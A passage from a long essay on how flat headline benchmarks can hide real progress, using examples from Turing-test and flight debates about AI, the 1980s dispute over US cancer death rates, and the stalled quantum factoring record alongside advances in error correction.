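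That doesn't prove the judges were only guessing. The study's score was 0.03, calculated as right verdicts minus wrong ones as a share of all games, so zero means chance. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and at the upper end judges would be right more than twice as often as they were wrong. Hayes and Ford objected to this design in 1995 because a pass is only a failure to detect a difference, and a cleverer judge might detect one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar complaint about an earlier result in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, arguing that the test measures human gullibility and that a trained judge with hours to spend would be harder to fool. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) adds that models have passed only a very simple version of the test.

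The share of judges fooled is also a poor guide to how much programs have improved. The 1991 winner fooled half its judges, a slightly larger share than the Finnish study's 16 wrong verdicts in 36. But the 1991 rules confined each conversation to one topic and banned trick questions, so the two tests didn't set the same task.

Hayes and Ford's position would not have ruled out language models, though the slogan "stop copying humans" would have. They defended translation programs that relied on statistics from large collections of text, and advised researchers to try any method that seemed plausible. They were less successful at predicting what such methods would produce. They thought conversation might always remain beyond computers and that a truly human-like program would be "nearly useless". They also expected AI techniques to add up to a machine that was superhuman in some ways and "curiously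 inept" in others, and so could not pass the Turing test without disguising its talents. Language models pass it with much the same uneven abilities.

Whitby's demand that understanding come first is harder to defend. Aaronson, in *On overexcitable children* (2023), suggests that the deepest lesson of AI since Turing may be that a machine can come to understand something from a general learning rule and a vast number of examples, without its makers first working out what understanding means.

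Shieber was right about how the breakthrough would look. He wrote that progress lay in many small results, some of which might lead to a dramatic demonstration at an unpredictable time. But he also dismissed keyword-spotting and template-matching, which teams used in a series of text-analysis contests, as bigger springs. Someone applying the same standard in 1994 would probably have dismissed next-word prediction too, as shallow statistics that improved mainly by getting bigger. The comparison with flight is persuasive when everybody already knows which invention is the spring and which is the wing, but it gives no way to tell them apart beforehand.

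The chatbots of 2014 were easier to judge. In *no the turing test has not been passed* (2014), Shieber identified Goostman's methods as ELIZA's old ones, such as canned replies triggered by keywords. By 2023 Aaronson was using flight to make the opposite point, in a satire where farm parents tell their excited children that the Wrights' airplane is a toy and a "scientific dead-end". He had not contradicted himself, because the programs were different. GPT-4 had just earned an A on an economics exam where ChatGPT had earned a D three months earlier. In both years, the evidence about the programs supported his conclusion, and the comparison with flight only illustrated it.

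### One missing piece, or enough power?

People often argue to Brooks that AI, like flight before the Wright brothers, may be just one change of perspective away from success. For AI, success would mean general intelligence, and the change may be deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Less than a decade before the Wrights flew, Lord Kelvin and others declared heavier-than-air flight impossible. Brooks thinks they were probably discouraged because machines kept failing even though their wings and engines seemed good enough. People had not understood control, and the Wrights succeeded by developing it. Brooks accepts this history but thinks the comparison fails because AI lacks "at least a hundred such things".

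The Wrights needed a way to control the aircraft, but they also had to correct their lift calculations and work out how to design a propeller. Flight therefore required several advances, which supports Brooks's caution about AI, although it contradicts the simple story that control was the only missing piece.

Brooks's figure of a hundred has held up less well. To show what general intelligence would require, he described two jobs: caring for an ageing man at home, and designing the world's first dialysis ward. Much of the difficulty was in language. The care robot would have to understand a man who can't find the word he wants, and the planner would have to discuss documents with clients and explain its choices. Language models acquired much of this ability from one general method of training, so a count of missing abilities can greatly overstate the number of missing advances. Predicting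 text helps less with physical tasks, such as lifting a frail man out of bed.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Wrights. He collected engines' power-to-weight ratios and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He argued that insight and experiment affected who would fly first but not in which decade. More power also makes design easier, since an engine a hundred times stronger could lift even a crude machine. By analogy, people might build human-level AI soon after they can train a neural network the size of a human brain for the equivalent of a human lifetime. Kokotajlo considers flight only weak evidence for this.

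Kokotajlo notes that many of the steam entries in his data use the weight of a whole locomotive, which makes early engines look worse than they were. If the figures that Octave Chanute and Wilbur Wright gave in 1901 were right, engines were light enough before the wings and controls were ready, so something other than engine weight caused the last few years of delay. That is compatible with Kokotajlo's claim about the decade, but nobody can check what would have happened without the Wrights. On AI, his emphasis on scale has so far been a better guide than Brooks's list.

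### Langley's steam airplane

*Are LLMs a Langley steam plane?*, posted on the blog Observational Epidemiology in August 2025, makes a more pessimistic comparison. Samuel Langley's steam models of 1896 flew farther than the Wrights' first powered flights. They were marvellous engineering, but steam was a dead end because the future of flight lay in internal combustion. Language models might likewise be a major advance that something better will replace. The blogger leans towards this view but also considers a milder possibility, that the technology is sound and businesses are demanding too much of it too early. The post illustrates this with a Bob Newhart comedy routine in which a corporation tries to run an airline with the Wrights' first machine.

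The premise that a design with no future can produce impressive results is true, and Langley is a fair example. But steam probably didn't stop him, because his full-size machine, which failed in 1903, had a petrol engine. Some of his work also contributed to later aircraft, since the Wrights relied on his measurements of air pressure.

More importantly, the comparison doesn't show that language models resemble Langley's machine more than the Wrights'. An observer in 1896 would have had to ask whether the design could be scaled up to carry a pilot who could control it. For language models, the equivalent questions are whether they keep improving at harder tasks and what would stop them. Langley never flew a better machine after 1896. Language models have continued to improve since the post appeared, and now solve research-level mathematics problems. A different design may still replace them,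 but so far their record doesn't look much like Langley's.

### Choosing the example to fit the conclusion

One objection to all these writers is that anyone can choose a technology, a period and a measure to suit a conclusion. The record for the longest flight did not improve between 1896 and 1902, but engines got lighter. A slightly later period shows rapid progress even in distance, since the Wrights' longest powered flight grew about 150-fold from 1903 to 1905. Choosing a different invention can reverse the lesson. One reader answered Aaronson's satire with the Ford Flivver, a small airplane that Ford began developing in 1925 as a Model T of the air. Enthusiasts expected everyone to own one, but that never happened.

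The objection defeats any claim that AI *will* follow the course of aviation, but not a claim that something is possible, because a single well-documented case is enough for that. Anyone who believes that a flat headline benchmark always means stalled research has to explain the Wrights' work in 1901 and 1902, however selectively the example was chosen. Finding out how often research progresses while benchmarks stay flat takes many cases, gathered without regard to how they turned out, as in a study of 37 technological trends. Kokotajlo asked for a similar survey of inventions that had a natural counterpart, to find out whether flight was typical.

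## The dispute over cancer death rates

Cancer researchers argued in public about which number should be their headline benchmark. The National Cancer Act of 1971 had greatly expanded American cancer research, an effort known as the war on cancer. In *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), the biostatisticians John Bailar and Elaine Smith called the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined the best single measure of progress. They concluded that the United States was losing the war by that measure.

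### Adjusting for age

Between 1962 and 1982, yearly cancer deaths in the United States rose by 56%, from 278,562 to 433,795. Part of the increase came from population growth, so deaths per 100,000 people rose by only 25%. Much of the rest came from an ageing population, since older people die of cancer far more often. Bailar and Smith adjusted for age and found that the death rate had risen by 8.7%, from 170.2 to 185.1 per 100,000.

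A population with only two age groups, 30–34 and 65–69, can show how the adjustment works. In 1950 the cancer death rates in these groups were 25.1 and 597.6 per 100,000, according to a letter by Deborah del Junco and John Annegers replying to the paper. If the older group makes up 20% of the population, the overall rate is 0.8 × 25.1 + 0.2 × 597.6, or about 140. If its share grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to about 197, although the rate in each group has not changed.

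To remove this effect, statisticians choose a standard population and keep its age shares fixed. The adjusted rate for a year is the sum of *wᵢrᵢ* over all age groups, where *rᵢ* is that year's death rate in group *i* and *wᵢ* is the group's share of the standard population. The table shows the adjusted rates for 1950 and 1980 under two possible standards.

| Deaths per 100,000 | 1950 | 1980 | Change |
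|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 30–34 | 25.1 | 17.3 | −31% |
| Ages 65–69 | 597.6 | 722.7 | +21% |
| Adjusted rate, older group 30% of standard | 196.9 | 228.9 | +16% |
| Adjusted rate, older group 5% of standard | 53.7 | 52.6 | −2% |

When rates fall among the young and rise among the old, whether the overall rate goes up or down can depend on the choice of standard population. In this example, it goes up whenever the older group makes up more than about 6% of the standard population. Bailar and Smith used the actual American population of 1980, with all its age groups.

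### Why survival and incidence can mislead

Bailar and Smith admitted that a writer could choose measures to convey "any impression from overwhelming success against cancer to disaster". The National Cancer Institute, which ran the federal research programme, preferred to judge past progress by survival, the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis. Adjusted for deaths from other causes, survival had risen from 46.8% for white patients diagnosed in 1973 to 49.2% for those diagnosed in 1978.

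Screening changes who counts as a patient, so it can raise the five-year survival rate without anyone living longer. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients survive for five years. Better tests then add 20 people whose growths look malignant under a microscope but would never have harmed them. The survival rate rises from 40% to 50%, because 60 of 120 patients now survive. Trials of lung cancer screening had produced this pattern. Doctors found more cancers in the screened groups than in the control groups, at earlier stages and with much better survival, but the death rate hardly differed. Earlier diagnosis also starts the five-year count sooner, so survival can improve even if a patient dies on the same day as before.

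Diagnosing harmless growths also inflates incidence, the rate of new diagnoses. Reported breast cancer jumped in 1974, after the public learned that the wives of the President and Vice President had the disease and a campaign promoted screening. Breast cancer deaths showed no matching change. Studies often found microscopic prostate tumours in about a quarter of old men, yet doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in no more than 1.2% of men a year at any age.

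Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (1987), examined whether the gains in survival were real or "a statistical mirage". According to The Cancer Letter's *Progress Measures "Adequate," Committee Says* (1988), they concluded that survival really had improved for 11 of 12 types of cancer, but often by less than the published rates implied.

Some colleagues wanted Bailar and Smith to leave lung cancer out of the total, since smoking had caused nearly all of its increase. Without it, the adjusted death rate fell by 13% after 1950 instead of rising by 8%. Bailar and Smith replied that anyone who did this should also leave out stomach and cervical cancer, whose decline had little to do with treatment. Without all three, the rate was 130.1 in 1950 and 128.9 in 1980. They called 35 years of work on treatment "a qualified failure", urged a shift towards prevention, and thought the Institute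 had no realistic chance of reaching its goal of halving the death rate by 2000.

### The replies

Vincent DeVita, the Institute's director, and David Korn of Stanford University answered that the death rate lagged behind the research. They wrote that for many cancers, deaths in 1982 reflected diagnosis and treatment from 1972 to 1975 or earlier. The oncologist Ezra Greenspan gave the example of breast cancer. Half of all patients lived at least seven years after diagnosis, and doctors had begun to use chemotherapy widely after surgery only in the 1980s.

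Bailar and Smith replied that most cancer deaths occur within two or three years of diagnosis. Breast cancer, the main exception, accounted for only 9% of cancer deaths, so any major improvement by 1981 should have appeared in the 1983 figures. They would not accept "rosy rhetoric about research results still in the pipeline" as an excuse.

Other critics objected to adding all cancers together. Cancer is a group of at least 100 diseases, and a cure for a rare one can be a major scientific advance but barely affect the total. Better treatment roughly halved the death rates for the main childhood cancers after the 1970s, but children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the 529,904 American cancer deaths in 1993, or 0.3%. Bailar argued that using the combined rate stops people from reporting only the cancers that support their argument. That is a good reason to publish it, but it is still not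 a sensitive test of whether research is producing better treatments.

Del Junco and Annegers pointed out that death rates had fallen in every age group from 30 to 49. Bailar and Smith answered that the rate had fallen by only 8 deaths per 100,000 at ages 30–34, but had risen by 125 per 100,000 at ages 65–69. Another letter proposed counting the years of life lost before age 65, a measure that had improved by 4.1% between 1979 and 1984. Bailar and Smith objected that this would value some lives less than others and some not at all. This part of the disagreement was about ethics, so better data could not have settled it.

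The most useful reply came from Richard Doll, the British epidemiologist who had helped to show in 1950 that smoking causes lung cancer. In *Progress Against Cancer* (1989), he accepted the death rate as the right measure but rejected using a single rate for all ages. A cancer at 70 may result from smoking that began half a century earlier, so the single rate mixes the effects of recent research with those of old habits. Cancers in people under 45 can reflect only fairly recent causes and treatments, so progress should appear first in the death rate for that group.

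In England and Wales, cancer death rates among people under 20 fell by about 40% between the early 1950s and the early 1980s. Doll attributed this fall almost entirely to treatment. For adults aged 20 to 44, he examined 49 types of cancer, counting men and women separately. Death rates had fallen by more than 10% for 28 and risen by more than 10% for 13. Doll concluded that "we are clearly winning the war".

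Doll's method is better suited to forecasting than to measuring the present burden of cancer, which falls mostly on the old. It also doesn't separate the effects of treatment from those of prevention. Lung cancer deaths among men aged 20 to 44 fell by 55%, for example, mainly because the men smoked less and their cigarettes delivered less tar. Doll warned that trends among the young could be misleading for breast and prostate cancer.

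### Three kinds of evidence

The Senate worried that discoveries about cells and molecules had not lowered the death rate. The Senate asked the Institute to convene a committee on how to measure progress, according to the National Academies' *Monitoring and Reporting*. The public health researcher Lester Breslow led the committee, and Bailar was a member. The committee reported to the Senate in 1988 and published a summary, *Measurement of progress against cancer*, in 1990.

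*Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) later described the three kinds of evidence the committee proposed. Direct measures, which the committee treated as central, are deaths, new cases, and the length and quality of patients' survival. Portents of change are developments that should affect those figures later, such as a fall in smoking. Advances in knowledge are research findings that may eventually help patients.

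According to the summary printed in The Cancer Letter, the committee wanted researchers to estimate each link between a finding and its effect on people, not simply count discoveries. For a new treatment, this would include estimating how well it works and how many doctors will adopt it. The committee also told researchers to remember "past failures in translating the possible into the achieved".

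Doll cited trials in which tamoxifen, a drug that blocks the action of oestrogen on breast tumours, reduced the annual odds of death by about 20% among women aged 50 and over. Too few women had taken it for long enough to change the national figures, but the trials and a count of prescriptions would have allowed a rough forecast of its effect on them.

### Opposite movements within the total

By 1997 Bailar had 12 more years of data. Bailar and Gornik found that the cancer death rate rose from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to a peak of 203.0 in 1991, then fell to 200.9 in 1994. The 1994 rate was only 1% below the peak and still 6% above the 1970 rate. These rates are not comparable with those in the 1986 paper because Bailar and Gornik used the 1990 population as their standard.

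This small change was the net result of two much larger ones. Between 1970 and 1994, the death rate fell by about 25% among people under 55 and rose by 15 to 20% among those aged 55 and over. The older group was smaller, but its death rate was so much higher that the increase there outweighed the decrease among younger people.

The choice of standard population also affected the public argument. The Department of Health and Human Services and the American Cancer Society had recently announced progress using rates adjusted to the populations of 1940 and 1970. Bailar and Gornik objected that the 1940 population was much younger and so gave more weight to the age groups where death rates were falling. They saw little reason to change the 1986 conclusion, but they expected the decline to continue, mainly because people had been smoking less.

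### The rate since 1991

The death rate continued to fall through 2023, the latest year covered by the American Cancer Society's *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026). It was then 141.4 per 100,000, 34% below its 1991 peak. Siegel and colleagues estimate that 4.8 million more people would have died if the rate had stayed at that peak. Like Bailar, they consider mortality a better indicator of progress than incidence or survival.

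The new rate uses the population of 2000 as its standard, so it can't be compared with the 203.0 in the 1997 paper. On the newer standard, the 1991 peak was 215.4, according to Bailar's 2003 essay *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The number of deaths has kept rising because the population has grown and aged. Siegel and colleagues expect 626,140 deaths in 2026, 44% more than in 1982.

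The cancer death rate took decades to fall back to its 1970 level. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) puts the 1970 rate at 249.3 for men and 163.0 for women. Bailar's essay gives 252.6 and 169.6 for 1999, so both rates were still slightly higher after nearly three decades of the war on cancer. By 2006 the rate was 11% below its 1970 level for men and 6% below for women. Bailar and Smith were right to doubt the Institute's goal of halving the rate by 2000, since even in 2023 it was only about a third lower than in 1984.

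Doll's forecast also held up well. In the 2003 essay, Bailar reported that the decline had begun among people under 20 and grew smaller with age. By Doll's method, colorectal cancer is now a cause for concern. Between 2014 and 2023 the overall American death rate from the disease fell by 1.3% a year, but among adults under 55 it rose by about 1% a year. *Cancer mortality projections through 2026 among young adults* covers ages 25 to 49 in 15 countries. It projects lower death rates for all cancers combined in every country, but higher colorectal cancer death rates in several, including the United States and Britain.

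### What brought the rate down

Siegel and colleagues credit the fall in cancer death rates since 1991 largely to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, but they do not say how much each contributed. Bailar's rates for the early 1990s and Siegel's for 2019 to 2023 use the same standard population, so comparing them gives a rough idea of which cancers contributed most to the fall.

| Deaths per 100,000 | About 1991 | 2019–2023 | Fall | Share of that sex's total fall |
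|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all cancers | 279.1 | 171.5 | 107.6 | |
| Men, lung cancer | 89.9 | 37.2 | 52.7 | 49% |
| Women, all cancers | 175.6 | 126.3 | 49.3 | |
| Women, lung cancer | 37.7 | 27.1 | 10.6 | 22% |
| Women, breast cancer | 31.7 | 19.2 | 12.5 | 25% |

Lung cancer alone accounts for about half of the fall among men and a fifth of the fall among women. Less smoking probably explains most but not all of this. Over the past decade, men's lung cancer deaths fell by 4.7% a year while new cases fell by only 3.0%, a difference that Siegel and colleagues attribute to earlier detection and better treatment. But less smoking also helped reduce deaths from other cancers, such as colorectal cancer.

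In 1986, Greenspan used breast cancer to argue that results were coming. The breast cancer death rate has fallen by 44% since 1989, and a study that Siegel and colleagues cite attributes three-quarters of the decline to treatment and the rest to screening. For cancer as a whole, another study they cite estimates that longer survival among patients diagnosed at the same stage prevented nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019.

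Several newer treatments depend on laboratory work from the 1970s and 1980s. Five-year survival with chronic myeloid leukaemia rose from 22% in the mid-1970s to 70% in 2015–2021, thanks to drugs that block an overactive enzyme. In 1973 the geneticist Janet Rowley showed that the abnormal chromosome in these leukaemia cells forms when two chromosomes exchange pieces. During the 1980s researchers found that this exchange creates a fused gene, which makes the enzyme. The United States approved imatinib, the first drug to block the enzyme, in 2001.

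The death rate from melanoma, a skin cancer, shows the lag more clearly because earlier diagnosis can't inflate it. It was flat from 1988 to 2013, then fell by nearly 6% a year until 2017 as new drugs for advanced disease came into use. One of them, ipilimumab, blocks a molecule that restrains immune cells. French researchers described the gene for that molecule in 1987, and regulators approved the drug in 2011. For most of those years, no one could have told from the melanoma death rate that an effective treatment was coming.

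Antibody drugs followed a similar path. The issue of The Cancer Letter that carried the committee's summary in 1988 also reported that Ira Pastan's laboratory at the National Cancer Institute had cloned the part of a mouse antibody that binds to tumour cells. The laboratory planned to join it to a human part that would provoke a stronger immune attack. Nine years later, American regulators approved rituximab, a part-mouse, part-human antibody from another laboratory, for lymphoma.

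These drugs have changed the outlook for many patients, but so far they explain only a modest part of the overall decline. For example, all types of leukaemia together will cause about 4% of American cancer deaths in 2026.

### Judging claims of a lag

Both sides expected the later fall in death rates, so it doesn't by itself show that Bailar's critics were right. In a 1987 letter, Bailar and Smith predicted that lung cancer deaths would fall as people smoked less, and that this would "far outweigh all the advances in treatment since 1950". The lung cancer figures for men largely support their emphasis on prevention, but the breast cancer, leukaemia and melanoma figures support the people who said that treatment research needed more time.

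Prevention also depended on research. Peter Greenwald of the National Cancer Institute pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned* that scientists had to establish that tobacco causes cancer before anyone could act on it. That foundational discovery took longer to affect death rates than most drugs do. Doll and others published strong evidence in 1950, but the total cancer death rate did not begin to fall until after 1991, because people were slow to stop smoking and the cancers took decades to develop.

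Bailar's warning about promises still holds. The 1986 paper listed chemotherapy, virology and immunology among the approaches that had delivered less than they seemed to offer. In 1997 Bailar and Gornik wrote that hopes for molecular medicine might prove justified, but that the arguments were "similar in tone and rhetoric" to earlier ones. In 2003 Bailar reminded readers of interferon, interleukin and angiostatin, all once the subject of exciting news stories. Some of the hopes came true, including several for immunology, but outsiders could not tell from the promises alone which ones would.

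Clinical trials were a better basis for predicting death rates. In the 1980s, trials had already shown that chemotherapy and tamoxifen reduced breast cancer deaths, and surveys could establish how many patients were receiving them. Anyone predicting a later fall in the death rate could cite both as evidence. Most of the hopes for molecular medicine in 1997 had no comparable trial evidence, so Bailar and Gornik were reasonable to discount them, even though some were later fulfilled.

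## Quantum computers and the factoring record

The headline benchmark for quantum computing is the largest number a quantum computer has factored, meaning split into smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it. This benchmark has hardly changed, even compared with the slow-moving cancer death rate. An IBM team factored 15 in 2001. By strict standards, nobody appears to have factored even 21 as of December 2026, although the machines have improved greatly.

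### Factoring as a public test

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses *qubits*, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. A set of qubits can hold a combination of every possible string of 0s and 1s, but reading them gives only one string, picked by chance. A quantum computer's speed comes from interference, as Naru News' *What is a quantum computer* explains. For a few kinds of problem, programmers can arrange the steps so that wrong answers cancel out and right answers add up.

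Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but factoring the product to recover them is very hard, and RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on that difficulty. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor the product quickly by finding how many steps a certain sequence takes to repeat. For 15, the sequence can be the remainders when the powers of 2 are divided by 15, which are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2² is 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, the sequence takes far too many steps to repeat for an ordinary computer to work through it.

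In *Measuring Quantum Progress* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued for factoring as the field's public measure. Anyone with a moderate interest in mathematics can understand the task. Hard examples are easy to produce, an ordinary computer can check the answer, and the result matters for encryption. The tasks researchers had used to show a quantum advantage, such as sampling from random circuits, were hard to check, hard to explain and of little practical use. Fortnow proposed that true quantum advantage will arrive when a quantum machine factors numbers that ordinary computers can't.

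Ordinary computers keep raising the factoring record. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a number 896 bits long. By some counts, the quantum record went from 15, which is four bits long, to 21 in about ten years. Cook (2025), in *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, calculates that at that rate, half a bit per decade, quantum computers would reach 1,024-bit RSA keys in about 20,000 years.

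### Why 21 is so much harder than 15

Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, explained why that extrapolation fails in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?* (2025). He compared the circuits, or sequences of operations, that a quantum computer would run to factor 15 and 21. The difficulty of running a circuit depends mainly on its number of *entangling gates*, operations that link two qubits. The 2001 circuit for 15 had six of them, plus two Toffoli gates, which act on three qubits and take six entangling gates each. Gidney puts the total at 21 entangling gates, although his breakdown adds up to 18. His own circuit for factoring 21 has 191 entangling gates and 369 Toffoli gates, equivalent to 2,405 entangling gates in all, or about 115 times his total for 15.

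Nearly all the gates go on multiplication. The machine keeps a running product and multiplies it by a series of fixed numbers, with a separate qubit controlling whether each multiplication happens. Each multiplier is the square of the one before, reduced to its remainder after division by the number to be factored. Starting from 2, the multipliers are:

| Number to factor | Multipliers |
|---|---|
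| 15 | 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 21 | 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4 |

Squaring 4 gives 16, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, and every later square also leaves 1. Squaring 16 gives 256, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 21, and squaring 4 gives 16 again, so the remainders alternate between 4 and 16 and never reach 1.

Multiplying by 1 takes no gates, so the machine needs to perform only two of the eight multiplications for 15 but all ten for 21. Factoring 21 therefore takes about four times as much work. The running product also starts at 1, so the first multiplication takes almost no work in either case. This saves half of the remaining work for 15 but only a tenth for 21, which widens the gap by a further factor of about 1.8.

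The one multiplication left for 15, by 4, also takes unusually few gates. Because 15 is one less than 16, doubling a four-digit binary number and taking the remainder after dividing by 15 moves its first digit to the end. Doubling 7 (0111) gives 14 (1110), and doubling 14 gives 28, which leaves a remainder of 13 (1101). Multiplying by 4 moves the digits two places, which the machine can do with two conditional swaps, using two Toffoli gates in total. For 21, the best circuit Gidney knows for multiplying by 4 and taking the remainder uses 41 Toffoli gates, about 20 times as many. Nine such multiplications account for all 369 Toffoli gates.

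These savings apply to 15 whichever starting number the algorithm uses. The record therefore began with an exceptionally easy case, which made the wait for the next step look like a stall. Gidney adds that the 2001 machine, which used atomic nuclei in a liquid as qubits, was of a type that nobody could scale up, and physicists still argue about whether it was properly quantum. If it doesn't count, the first real factoring of 15 was, in his view, a 2015 experiment with trapped ions, and the record has been flat for a much shorter time.

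### Why larger claims don't count

Several teams have reported factoring larger numbers. In 2012, for example, an experiment with photons factored 21, according to *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025). Gidney discounts these results because, as far as he knows, the designers of every circuit used information equivalent to knowing the factors, which let them skip the computationally demanding multiplications. John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alex Vargo made this criticism in 2013, as Ivezic recounts in *Why “They’ve Only Factored 15” Is the Wrong Way*. They pointed out that an experiment's difficulty depended on how far the team simplified the circuit, not on the size of the number.

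*Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks* (Schneier, 2025) discusses a paper in which Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus describe two other tricks. The first is to choose a number whose factors are almost equal, which makes them easy to find by trying numbers near its square root. For instance, the square root of 1,022,117 is about 1,011, and its factors are 1,009 and 1,013. Real RSA keys don't use such pairs. The second is to use an ordinary computer to turn the problem into an easier one before the quantum device starts. Gutmann and Neuhaus matched some of the records with a 1980s home computer, an abacus and a dog.

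Experts don't agree on what the record is. Fortnow put it at 21 in 2023. Schneier reported that the largest legitimate factoring was 35, but a reader replied with a sentence from the paper that recognized no legitimate factoring. It is much harder to establish that a quantum computer found the factors than to check that 3 times 7 is 21.

The QDay Prize showed how serious this problem is. It offered one bitcoin, worth about $77,000, to whoever solved the largest problem with Shor's algorithm on existing machines. The problems were small versions of another kind of encryption that the algorithm can break. In *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* (2026), Gidney gives two reasons for declining to enter. The first is that codebreaking with Shor's algorithm will need error correction, which current machines can't provide on the necessary scale. Entrants would therefore use uncorrected circuits,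 whose resource requirements and difficulties are completely different, so the contest would measure something irrelevant. The second is that the algorithm often solves small problems by accident. In an April Fools' paper the year before, he had "factored" every number up to 255 with a quantum computer, and the method worked just as quickly when he replaced the computer with a random number generator.

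The winner broke a 15-bit key, which the organizers announced as a 512-fold jump over the previous public demonstration. A programmer, Yuval Adam, then replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers and got indistinguishable results. A 15-bit key has at most 32,768 possible values, so a program that can check its guesses can easily find the key by guessing. Gidney concluded that the same entry would have succeeded in 1996, when quantum computers barely existed. The organizers later accepted his criticism. Stuart Shieber had objected to the Loebner Prize for similar reasons, but here the judges could have run a simple test for a trick themselves.

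### Error correction and the flat record

Current quantum computers make about one error per thousand gates, but breaking real encryption takes billions of gates. The only known way to run that many gates reliably is *quantum error correction*, which combines many unreliable *physical qubits* into one more reliable *logical qubit*.

An ordinary computer can correct errors by storing each bit three times and taking a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A quantum computer can't copy or read its qubits like this without disturbing them, so it uses extra qubits to check whether groups of other qubits are still consistent. The extra qubits and the checks also fail, so a larger code can correct more errors but also introduces more.

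Which effect wins depends on the physical error rate. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the relationship as

*p*_L ∝ (*p*/*p*_th)^((*d*+1)/2)

Here *p*_L is the logical error rate, *p* is the physical error rate and *p*_th is the threshold. The code distance *d* measures the code's redundancy and usually grows in steps of two. Each step divides the logical error rate by the ratio *p*_th/*p*, written Λ. The logical error rate therefore halves with each step if *p* is half the threshold, but doubles if *p* is twice the threshold, in which case adding qubits makes the machine worse.

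The factoring record is a clear case of a threshold effect. While the physical error rate *p* is above the error-correction threshold, engineers can make qubits ten times better without being able to factor a large number. Once *p* is below the threshold, they still need enough physical qubits to build many good logical qubits before the machine can factor such a number.

In a Hacker News discussion, a user called xscott wanted to see larger factorings before calling anything a breakthrough. Gidney replied that if the number of qubits doubled every year, the record would not improve for about eight years. The length of the largest factored number would then double each year, and RSA-2048, which uses 2,048-bit keys, would be broken after about 15 years in total. Seven doublings lead from 16 bits to 2,048, so the first visible progress would be factoring a number about 16 bits long, on a machine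 with 256 times as many qubits as at the start. If the number of qubits instead grew tenfold each year, the record would stay flat for three years and RSA-2048 would be broken two years later.

The factoring record is least useful as a warning when progress is fastest. Westerbaan (2026) warns in *If quantum computers were such an imminent threat...* that by the time a quantum computer factors a 32-bit number, codebreaking machines will be "uncomfortably close".

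### The measures that have moved

According to Gidney, gate error rates have fallen from about 10% in 1996 to about 0.1%. The more direct test of progress is whether logical errors fall as the error-correcting code grows. Google's *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reported the first experiment to show this, though the drop was small. Google improved the result in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), and Lavasani and colleagues at Quantinuum, a rival company that uses trapped ions, went much further.

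| Date | Machine | Largest code distance | Logical errors per cycle at that distance | Reduction per step (Λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Google, superconducting circuits | 5 | 2.914% | 1.04 |
| August 2024 | Google, superconducting circuits | 7 | 0.143% | 2.14 |
| October 2026 | Quantinuum, trapped ions | 7 | 0.0005% | 12 |

The number of physical qubits needed depends heavily on Λ, the factor by which errors fall at each step. Suppose a logical qubit may fail at most once in ten billion cycles. By a rough calculation, reaching that level from Google's 2024 result, with a Λ of 2.14, takes 22 more steps and about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. From Quantinuum's result, with a Λ of 12, it takes five more steps and about 430.

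The calculation assumes that Λ stays constant as codes grow, which nobody has shown at that size. In a simpler type of code, Google found that errors striking many qubits at once, about once an hour, limited the benefit of adding more qubits. Quantinuum's figure for its largest code rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be nearly twice as high. Quantinuum's machine also takes milliseconds per cycle, whereas Google's takes about a microsecond. Most of these experiments only stored information, but Lavasani and colleagues also ran logical gates in their two smaller codes, and errors per gate fell from about 0.07% to 0.007%.

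Researchers have lowered their estimates of the size of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* (2025) puts the 2012 estimate at a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) reduced it to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*. Gidney (2025) reduced it to less than a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, assuming the same hardware. Much of this last reduction came from a 2024 discovery by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher, who found how to do the arithmetic approximately and in small pieces. This cut the logical qubits needed from about three per bit of the key to about half of one. Their method took 1,000 times as many operations as earlier methods, which Google's researchers reduced to about twice as many as earlier methods.

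The estimates from 2026 mostly assume different hardware. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), by a group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), relies on atoms that lasers can move, which allows more compact codes than a fixed grid does. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, uses superconducting qubits designed so that their errors are almost entirely of one of the two basic kinds, and the code has to correct only that kind. The running times for the Caltech design come from Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* (2026).

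| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubits multiplied by days |
|---|---|---|---|
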